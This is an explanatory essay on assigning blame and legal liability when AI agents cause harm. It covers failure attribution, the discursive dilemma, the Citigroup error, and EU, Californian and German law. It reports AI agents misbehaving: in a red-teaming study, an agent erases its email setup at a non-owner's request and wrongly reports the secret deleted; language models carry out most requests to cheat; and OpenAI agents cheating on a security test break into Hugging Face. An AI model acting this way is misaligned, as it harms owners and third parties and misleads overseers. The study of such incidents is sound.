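1. **Check the test and the surroundings.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the same agent with one part of its environment changed before blaming the agent. If bookings fail only through one hotel's website, the website may be at fault. A model that can run code can help with this. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best such system reached an agreement score of 0.833 with human labels, where 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.929 with one another. Weaker models too often mistook an agent's failure for a defect in the task.
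2. **Use log reading to make a shortlist.** Several different models should read the log and rank the suspects, including agents that did nothing, with "nobody" as a permitted answer. A shortlist is much more reliable than a single name. On one set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program put the labelled step first 37 per cent of the time, but among its top three 78 per cent of the time.
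3. **Stop there if the failure was cheap and easy to reverse.** The company can store the shortlist as a tentative result and look for agents or steps that recur across many failures. It should not discipline an employee or claim money from a supplier on this evidence.
4. **Replay the shortlisted steps if the harm was serious or keeps recurring.** As when it plants errors, the company should work in a copy of the system. It should change suspected steps together as well as separately, in case the harm was overdetermined. If it can't recreate the original conditions, it should say how closely the new runs followed the old one.
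5. **Bring in people when the result will affect someone's money, job or rights.** Human review is also necessary when replay is impossible, when the models disagree, or when the complaint is that an agent failed to act. At least two reviewers should read the log separately before they see the automated ranking, so that it does not steer them to the same answer.
6. **Keep the program's proposal separate from the human decision.** A named person should sign the decision and record the duties, evidence and replays behind it. An agent's owner or supplier can then challenge a particular duty or ask for another replay.

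## Judging blame, including when nobody is at fault

The person who signs a finding of fault has to show more than that someone's action made a difference. Four questions help to establish whether a party failed to do something that it could and should have done:

1. Did the party have a duty at the time? The duty may come from a law, a contract or a job description, or from the general obligation not to damage what belongs to other people.
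2. Did the party breach that duty?
3. Did the party know what could follow, or have reason to know?
4. Could the party have acted otherwise? This depends on its authority, and on whether it had the time and information to use that authority.

If the answer to any of these is "no", the party is usually not to blame, but someone else may be. A reviewer who had 24 seconds per booking could not have checked each one properly, but the manager who set that workload could have reduced it.

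### An agent erases its email setup

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that tests all four questions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, with an email account and access to a chat server. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris and used Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

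Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a secret and emailed it a made-up password. Ash then mentioned in a shared chat channel that the secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. It offered several alternatives, including resetting the whole account, which it warned would delete every email. It suggested that the cleanest solution was for Natalie to delete the message from her own sent folder, but she asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for other solutions, described the reset as "nuclear", and asked her to confirm. She approved it twice. Ash then erased its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Chris had to reinstall the software by hand.

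Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and leave the question open, but the four questions give at least partial answers.

Natalie, the requester, had the ordinary duty not to damage other people's property, but she did not breach it, because the project had invited its researchers to try to break the agents. She would clearly deserve blame if she had done this to a stranger's agent, since Ash had warned her and she could have stopped at any point. The warning turned out to be exaggerated, because the messages survived, but that would not excuse a requester who believed it. Blame, like the degree of blame calculated earlier, depends on what a person expected to happen.

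Chris, the owner, learned about the request only afterwards, so we have to judge Chris on what should have been arranged beforehand. An owner who gives an agent control of an email account has good reason to limit who can order drastic actions. Ash's instructions named its owner, but nothing stopped Ash from carrying out a destructive request from someone else. Leaving out such a limit would be a breach of duty in a business, but here it was part of the design of an experiment meant to discover how agents behave under pressure.

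The research team deployed the agents, gave them unrestricted command-line access, and left Ash without a tool for deleting individual emails. It had good reason to expect trouble because it had asked twenty people to try to cause it. The isolated machines helped keep the damage in this incident within the project. A company that gave an agent the same powers and let the public talk to it would have no such defence. It would also deserve more blame than a careless customer, because it could have protected the account against all its customers at once.

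Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, as many companies would want, but it asked the person who had requested the reset. A confirmation protects the owner only if it goes to the owner, and the people who set up the agent decide where it goes.

Moonshot AI developed the model, which gave way when someone kept asking. Developers have reason to expect this kind of failure, because language models receive instructions and other text in the same form and can't reliably tell whose instructions have authority. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a basic feature of current models, which one company could not simply have fixed. Moonshot also had no control over Ash's tools. To blame the company, an investigator would need evidence that it hid the weakness or took less care than its competitors. One incident can't show either, and agents in the same study running on Anthropic's Claude Opus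 also carried out most requests from people who did not own them.

Other agents' opinions were no help. The next day Ash published a post saying that "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting Natalie's password without authorisation, although Natalie had asked for it to be deleted.

### Vague instructions and honesty

Natalie's request was explicit, but people who delegate often give an agent only a goal, and can later say they never asked for what it did to reach it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating this way makes people less honest.

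Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the job to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, which showed honest reports, occasional cheating or a six every time. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

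| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through rules they wrote | About 75% |
| Through examples they chose | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in nearly the same way. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a person who reported ten sixes gained only 25 cents over an honest report.

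The 15 per cent figure depends partly on how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. They counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when they measured the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

People who picked a dishonest set of examples probably knew what they would get. A separate group looked at each set and predicted how the program would behave, and the most common prediction was correct for every set. A principal who sets a goal that plainly rewards cheating therefore has a weaker claim to ignorance. An investigator should ask both what the instruction said and what a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do with it.

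Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with AI agents. They had 390 people write instructions for both, and paid 975 others to act as the human agents. People asked for about as much cheating from humans as from machines. In a further experiment, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines.

Human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness often failed to stop them. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions.

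The models were from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. But a company that replaces clerks with AI agents may lose people who would have refused a dishonest order. If it knows this and adds no other check, it has less excuse when an agent carries out such an order.

### A payment that most reviewers opposed

A group can do the wrong thing even when every member passes the four questions. Suppose three reviewers each say whether an invoice is genuine and whether it is within budget, and the software pays it if a majority says yes to each question.

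| | Genuine? | Within budget? | Should the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The software pays, although only A thinks it should. Suppose the invoice then turns out to be a forgery. C noticed this and said so. A and B missed it, but if the forgery was good and they made all the usual checks, they breached no duty. B and C both opposed the payment, but each could have blocked it only by giving an answer they believed to be false. B would have had to call the invoice a forgery, and C would have had to say it was over budget.

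Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it need not be rare. If each reviewer says yes to each question 90 per cent of the time, independently, the software will pay about four invoices in every hundred against the wishes of most reviewers. Counting votes on the final question would prevent this, but the company would then be rejecting an invoice that most reviewers considered genuine and most considered affordable, so it could not give the supplier a reason that a majority accepted.

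Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees study responsibility voids, which are outcomes for which no individual is responsible. A strict test would hold people responsible only if they could have guaranteed a different outcome, and in a vote almost nobody can. According to Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees therefore used a looser test, which asks whether a person failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. They still found that, unless one person dictates the result, a voting procedure allows voids or fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different parts of the decision.

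In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit treat some organised groups as agents in their own right. A company's procedures for forming judgements can produce a judgement that most of its members reject, and the company can notice this and change the procedures. On this view, the company can deserve blame for paying the false invoice even if no reviewer does. This reasoning would not apply to the stock market in the flash crash, because its thousands of traders had no shared procedure for deciding anything.

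Blaming the company is reasonable here, but the inquiry should not end there. If the person who chose the voting rule knew about the dilemma, or had seen earlier payments go through against most reviewers' wishes, the four questions may still identify an individual to blame.

### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Jiang and Naumov offer a formal way to look for that individual. They begin with a strict definition, under which a party is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have taken an action that would have prevented it, whatever the other parties went on to do.

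Suppose two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms in the river is enough to kill the fish. If both factories decide at the same moment whether to dump it, neither can guarantee the fish will live, because the other might dump its share. If the fish die, nobody is responsible under the definition.

Now suppose that factory A decides first and factory B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, nobody is responsible, because again neither factory could have guaranteed a good outcome. But A could have prevented this gap by holding back, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore responsible for the gap, which is called second-order responsibility.

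Jiang and Naumov also give an everyday example. If a member of a conference committee fails to review a paper, that person is responsible. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a substitute, the search for a responsible party moves up another level. They prove that this search always ends, because when n parties act once each, in a fixed order, and the outcome breaks the rules, at least one party is responsible at level n or below.

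An alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by working together. This also fills the gap, but the group's members can then blame one another, whereas higher-order responsibility assigns blame to individuals.

The theory gives a strange result when A dumps its waste and B does not. A alone killed the fish, but under the theory A is responsible only at the second level, because B might have dumped too. The ordinary but-for test gives a better answer. The theory is therefore more convincing as a guide to designing procedures than as a way to judge past conduct. Road rules about who gives way already work like this, since they put drivers in an order that makes it clear who should have stopped. The company with the false invoice could do the same by treating the three reviewers' answers as advice and having one person decide after seeing them. That person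 could always refuse to pay, so there would be no gap in responsibility.

### The debate over responsibility gaps

Some philosophers agree with Matthias that machines that keep learning after delivery create responsibility gaps that better procedures can't close. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no such gaps. Some harms, like an accident that happens despite every reasonable precaution, are nobody's fault, and looking for a culprit is a mistake. In other cases, the people who designed, built or regulated the machine are indirectly to blame. The maker of Matthias's lift could not have predicted that particular executive's delay, but could have expected a lift that learns by trial and error to leave people waiting sometimes, and could have programmed a maximum wait.

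Luciano Floridi proposed a third approach in 2016 for harms that result from many actions, none of which is wrong in itself. He would hold everyone whose action contributed fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, but allow that default to be overridden. The two booksellers with the runaway textbook price would both be held responsible without proof that they were careless, so each would have a reason to watch how the programs behave together. The law sometimes imposes liability without fault in a similar way.

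Floridi's proposal is useful for deciding who should explain and repair a harm, but it is too broad as a theory of blame. In a long supply chain, it would initially treat a company that rented out ordinary storage like the company that wrote the faulty rule. Blame should depend on what each company could have known and changed.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right about most cases. People decide what to deploy, what limits to set and how closely to watch it, and they can usually foresee the general kind of harm, if not the details. But sometimes nobody deserves blame. A deployer may measure an agent's error rate, tell customers what it is and have good reasons to accept it, and the agent may then make one of the expected errors. The deployer can still owe the customer an explanation and a remedy.

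### The moral crumple zone

People looking for someone to blame can also stop too early, at whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

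Naming an owner for every AI agent could leave one person with blame that others should share. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, discusses guidance from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that recommends naming a human accountable for every decision, while keeping responsibility shared among everyone who built and deployed the system. The post points out that a company can name someone far more easily than it can arrange for responsibility to be shared. The named person may then be an employee who signed off on a system they did not design and could not easily stop.

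A trading error at Citigroup looked like a clear case for a crumple zone, because it began with one person's typing mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, which created an order for $444 billion.

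The mistake was hard to notice on screen. Because a data feed had failed, the box where the trader checked the value multiplied the quantity by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system let users override. Automatic blocks removed $248 billion of the order, and the trader clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the remaining total as about $196 billion. The selling began less than a minute after the first pop-up. The trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes later, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European share indices had briefly dropped.

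The trader made avoidable mistakes. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct value, and the pop-up had a "Cancel all" button. But at two seconds each, 711 warnings would have taken almost 24 minutes to read. People who regularly see that many warnings will learn to click past them.

Citigroup had more reason to know about the danger and more power to prevent it. Since 2013 its New York desk had used a block that cancelled any basket of shares above a set total value. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. In March 2020 the firm had also raised the price movement that triggered a suspension of trading in a share from 5 to 15 per cent, and it had not reviewed the setting since. The team that normally monitored these orders had handed the work to another desk because of staff leave. That desk did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually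 large orders, and its staff were calling other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. Citigroup introduced the missing block 11 days after the error.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024) reports that the two regulators investigated in parallel and that the failures went back to April 2018. Citigroup received a 30 per cent discount on the FCA's fine because it did not dispute the FCA's findings (Fortune, 2024).

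So in the regulators' findings, the nearest human did not take the blame. This was partly because financial rules already gave the firm a duty to maintain effective controls, and investigators had detailed records of the settings, the alerts and what the trader saw. A small company that rents AI agents may have no such duty or records. This is only one case, and public fines don't show how a firm treats its employee in private.

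There is some evidence that people in ordinary workplaces have to explain decisions made by software. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, who received suggestions from software but made the final decision and answered for it themselves. Five worked in banks where software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Some knew of customers who had gone bankrupt after an illness or a natural disaster, but they had little opportunity to record this in the software or change the result.

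The other five workers used systems that assigned shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions such as whom to hire. They could follow the software without giving a reason, but had to justify doing anything else. This makes it harder to say that a worker could have acted otherwise, because someone who is formally allowed to overrule the software may still expect trouble for doing so.

Lee and colleagues call the mismatch between answering for a decision and having authority over it an accountability-authority asymmetry. Their interviews are good evidence that it exists, but they don't show how common it is. Each arrangement also came from a different type of workplace, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the software's role from that of the job. A bank worker who has to explain a refusal is accountable, which is different from taking the blame, and the interviews don't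 establish how often employers punished anyone for a decision the software made.

SmarterArticles also describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. Employers in the study expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain those decisions tended to become pressure to accept the software's answer.

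Before a company names someone the owner of an AI agent, it should check that the person can find out why the agent acted, has time to review its work, and can overrule or stop it without having to fight for permission. If the bookings manager at the travel company can only apologise to customers, the company should say that this is the manager's only duty and choose an owner who has the power to change the agent.

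## Making someone pay: liability and penalties

When a travel company ruins a customer's holiday, the customer can claim the money back from the company that sold the trip without knowing which agent, employee or supplier deserves blame. Liability may apply without blame, and several legal rules let victims recover their losses without a full account of what went wrong. Some of these rules give firms much stronger reasons than others to prevent further accidents.

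### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence requires the most attribution. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen. These requirements are close to the conditions for blame. If ten firms contributed to a system, the claimant has to find the breach among their settings, instructions and updates.

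An employer is liable when an employee wrongs someone while doing the job, even if the employer trained and supervised the employee well. If one of three nurses at a hospital carelessly injures a patient, the patient may not need to prove which nurse did it, because the hospital employs all three. But a person must still have committed a wrong, so the rule is hard to apply to AI agents, because the law does not treat a program as someone who can be careless.

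Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. For a defective product, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The maker can't escape liability by showing that it tested the product thoroughly.

A claimant has the least need to identify who within a firm was responsible when the law treats the firm as a single legal person, which can sign contracts and owe duties in its own name. The customer who paid for one plane ticket and received a bill for two only has to show what the company promised and what it did. Regulators can do the same. To fine Citigroup, they had to show that its controls were inadequate, but not which manager should have improved them. The SEC likewise penalised the trading firm Knight Capital rather than its programmers. Crimes that require intent are harder to attribute to a company, because a court may have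 to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

| Basis of the claim | What the claimant must show | What the claimant can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation, foreseeable damage | Whether anyone meant harm |
| Employer's liability | An employee's wrong, committed on the job | Whether the employer was careless |
| Strict product liability | Defect, damage, causation | Whether anyone was careless |
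| The firm's own obligation | What the firm owed and failed to do | Which person or program inside it failed |

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to give. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the airline argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for its website. The passenger didn't have to explain why the chatbot got the discount wrong.

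The security expert Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with software. This argument is convincing for a company's dealings with its customers, but it doesn't settle what the company's suppliers are liable for. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a case against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. An American court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be directly liable too.

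### When one party cannot pay

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist, causing €900,000 in losses. A court finds the start-up that wrote the driving software 60 per cent responsible, the robot's manufacturer 30 per cent and a mapping service 10 per cent, but the start-up then goes bankrupt.

If each party owes only its own share, the manufacturer pays €270,000, the mapping service pays €90,000, and the cyclist recovers €360,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can demand the whole sum from any liable party, which can then ask the others to contribute. The cyclist recovers everything, but the two solvent firms must cover the start-up's €540,000. If they divide it in proportion to their own shares, three to one, the manufacturer pays €675,000 in total and the mapping service €225,000.

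Other divisions are possible. The law could split the shortfall equally, or leave all of it with whichever firm the cyclist happened to sue.

| Rule | Cyclist recovers | Manufacturer bears | Mapping service bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its share | €360,000 | €270,000 | €90,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall split in proportion | €900,000 | €675,000 | €225,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall split equally | €900,000 | €540,000 | €360,000 |
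| Joint and several, shortfall stays with the mapping service | €900,000 | €270,000 | €630,000 |

The argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the cost of the start-up's bankruptcy, and the cyclist did nothing wrong and could not have checked the start-up's finances. The manufacturer chose to work with the start-up and could have asked it for proof of insurance. This reasoning is weaker for the mapping service, which may never have heard of the start-up. In the last row, the mapping service pays seven times its share, mainly because it still has money.

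Some legal systems compromise by making liability joint only for losses such as medical bills and missed wages. If those came to €600,000 and the other €300,000 was for pain and suffering, the cyclist would recover the full €600,000 plus 40 per cent of the €300,000, for a total of €720,000.

### Why sharing a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it

Dividing a loss fairly after an accident can make the accident more likely. Suppose four firms run parts of a system that will cause a loss of €100 million unless any one of them adds a €30 million safeguard. If each firm expects to bear a quarter of the loss, adding the safeguard would save it only €25 million, so none of them adds it.

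Joint and several liability doesn't change this if the firms later split the damages equally, because each still bears €25 million. An unequal split would help, because a firm that expected to bear 40 per cent of the loss would spend €30 million to save €40 million.

But if each of the four firms has a different safeguard to add, and each safeguard would prevent a separate €100 million loss, each firm must bear at least 30 per cent of the total before its own safeguard is worth buying. Those four shares add up to 120 per cent. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved more generally that when nobody can observe what each member of a team contributes, no rule that exactly divides the result among the members can give all of them the right incentive.

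Firms can sometimes solve the problem by agreement. In the first example, each could pay €7.5 million towards the safeguard and save €25 million. Such an agreement is realistic for four firms that know one another, but not for a supply chain in which most firms can't see beyond their direct partners.

Better attribution also helps, because Holmström's result depends on individual contributions being hidden. If one firm had a duty to add the safeguard and the records show that it didn't, a court can make that firm pay the whole €100 million. A firm that expects this will prefer to spend the €30 million.

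### Full liability, a single payer and insurance

When a court can't tell who failed, one remedy is to charge each firm the whole loss. The victim receives €100 million and the state keeps the other €300 million as a penalty. Holmström's own solution was similar, since it relied on an outsider who could collect more than the team had lost. Each firm now has €100 million at stake, but each would still prefer one of the others to pay for the safeguard. If they can't see one another's decisions, and each adds the safeguard with the same probability q, they will settle where acting costs as much as waiting:

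30 = 100 × (1 − q)³

The right-hand side is the loss multiplied by the chance that none of the other three firms acts. Solving for q gives about 0.33. The chance that nobody acts is (1 − q)⁴, or about 20 per cent, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least two firms pay for the same protection. The penalties could also bankrupt firms that had little to do with the loss.

Making one firm liable for everything avoids this waiting game. That firm has €100 million at stake and knows that nobody else will act, so it can add the safeguard itself or pay another firm to do so. The victim also knows whom to sue. The choice of firm matters, however. If it has no control over the others, it becomes a corporate version of the moral crumple zone. If it owns only €20 million, it can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend €30 million on prevention.

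Compulsory insurance would ensure the victim gets paid even then. Its effect on prevention depends on the premium, because a fully insured firm saves nothing by adding the safeguard if its premium stays the same whatever it does. A single insurer covering all four firms would bear the whole loss and could insist on the safeguard, whereas four separate insurers would each bear a quarter and have the same weak incentive as their clients.

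AI agents are also awkward to insure because many of them run on the same model. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims. If a faulty model update could affect all of them at once, the average may still be ten, but in a bad year there could be a thousand.

The best arrangement for most systems of agents is probably to make the firm that sells or runs the system liable to victims for any harm the system causes, and to require that firm to carry insurance. The firm can then use its records to recover money from whichever supplier was at fault. Victims would only have to identify the firm, and the firm would have a reason to keep good records.

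### The European Union's new product law

European law is about to move part of the way towards this. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market on or after that date, while products already on the market stay under the old rules. The original text left out products launched on 9 December itself, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

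A directive works through national laws, and not every country is ready. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but by 4 December Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria has a new law, an injured Austrian will probably have to rely on the old one, because people can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company.

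The new rules count software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Suppose a family buys a home assistant that uses an AI agent to control the heating. One January night the agent turns the heating off, and a pipe freezes, bursts and ruins the floors. The assistant combines the seller's software with another company's language model and a third company's weather service.

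The seller counts as the manufacturer if its name is on the product, even if somebody else built it. It is also liable for defective components it chose to include. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the family can claim against the model's developer as well. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer. A shop becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the family asking.

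A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product may change as it learns and the foreseeable ways it will interact with other products. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do is therefore a poor defence against a claim for compensation.

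A firm can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for certain products. It should rarely help the seller of an AI agent, because everyone in the industry knows that language models make mistakes. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by blaming changes after the sale if they came from an update it controlled, or from its failure to supply a necessary one.

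The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the rules on evidence make this easier:

- Once the family has made a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand.
- If the firm fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Such rules can include a requirement to keep logs.
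- If the damage is typical of a proven defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family has only to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The firm can rebut all these presumptions. The family doesn't have to explain how the model works, and a firm with good logs can defend itself much better than one without them.

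When several firms are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability). A hacker's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the firms owe, but carelessness by the family may. The firm that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law, so the division in the table above could depend on the country. A small software supplier can agree in advance with the manufacturer that it won't have to contribute. Neither firm can use a contract to limit what it owes the family.

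However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the destruction of private data. The damage to the family's floors qualifies. A duplicate plane ticket, a payment on a false invoice and a trader's losses in the flash crash do not, because they are purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the financial losses an AI agent causes. Victims of such losses have to rely on contract, negligence or other national rules, so the directive is least useful for the harm that agents built to book, pay and trade can most easily cause.

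### The AI Liability Directive and the argument over reviving it

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these victims. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in claims over harm from AI systems, unless the defendant rebutted that presumption. It left national law to decide which losses count, so it could have eased claims that product liability excludes. But it did not impose strict liability, so claimants would still have needed to show fault.

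The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it that October. Opinion in the European Parliament was already divided. Its research service had recommended a broader regulation covering all software, while its consumer protection committee thought any such law premature.

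The argument resumed in October 2026. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its law on the safety of AI systems.

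Kokalari's reply is reasonable about safety duties but doesn't address compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview by Jahangir (2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk explains that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Such a fine may deter a company, but it doesn't repay the person whose money an agent lost.

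### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has passed a much shorter law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail". It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

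The ban is narrow, because the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the travel company's agent books a hotel in the wrong country, the company can't argue that the agent made its own decision, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the mistake or that the model's supplier was mostly at fault. The law therefore blocks the argument that Air Canada tried, but claimants must still rely on the ordinary rules of negligence when a machine behaved unpredictably or several parties contributed to the harm.

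Another American case shows that a user's permission may not protect an agent's supplier either. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the agent in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, and that the case had gone to an appeals court by June. On this reasoning, even a perfect chain of delegation from the customer to the agent would not show that the website had agreed to the access.

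### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

German courts have been strict about false statements that AI systems generate. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to subscription scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found the system had confused them with other companies. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June 2026, while *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) dates the decision itself to 28 May.

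German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. As Vetrugno explains, the Munich court held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they combine sources into claims that appear on none of the cited pages. The court found that Google controls the system and is directly liable for the claims it generates. It also rejected the argument that users could check the summaries for themselves.

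Under the ruling, the publishers did not have to find the web page that led to the error or show which part of the model had mixed up the names. By the court's reasoning, a victim doesn't even have to warn Google first.

It is too early to conclude, as Vetrugno does, that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". The Munich court granted an interim injunction, which requires Google to stop making the statements but doesn't award damages, and Google was set to appeal, according to So. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under different laws, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry much more weight.

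In a later case in Aachen, a doctor would have had a strong claim even under the older rule. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, a feature that writes longer answers, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He told Google about the error the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. The court then prohibited the false answers.

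Such liability could become expensive. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10 per cent. The estimate is too high unless every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. But even if only one wrong summary in a million were defamatory, Google would produce more than 1,300 defamatory summaries a day at the estimated rate.

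### Harm that a model's developer may not have to pay for

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". One gap concerns harm caused during testing. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were trying to cheat on a security test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not get compensation under the EU's new product liability rules because it is a company. Even an injured individual's claim might fail if the developer proved that it had neither put the model on the market nor put it into service. A developer's own commercial use of a model in the EU can count as putting it into service, but courts have yet to decide whether a safety test qualifies.

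The EU's rules leave another gap because they exempt open-source software, including AI models, that people develop or share outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a product is liable for it. But if someone downloads the model and runs it directly, anyone injured as a result may have no manufacturer to claim against.

A developer can also argue that its model was sound and the customer misused it. In the heating example, it could say that the seller should have set a minimum temperature. The EU's rules excuse a component maker if the whole product's design caused the defect. This defence is fair when the seller was at fault, but it becomes a problem when the seller is insolvent and nobody can test whether a better model would have left the heating on.

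None of these gaps gives developers complete immunity. Hugging Face could sue for negligence or unauthorised access, and PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over allegedly defective design. But such claims usually require evidence of what the developer knew and did, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

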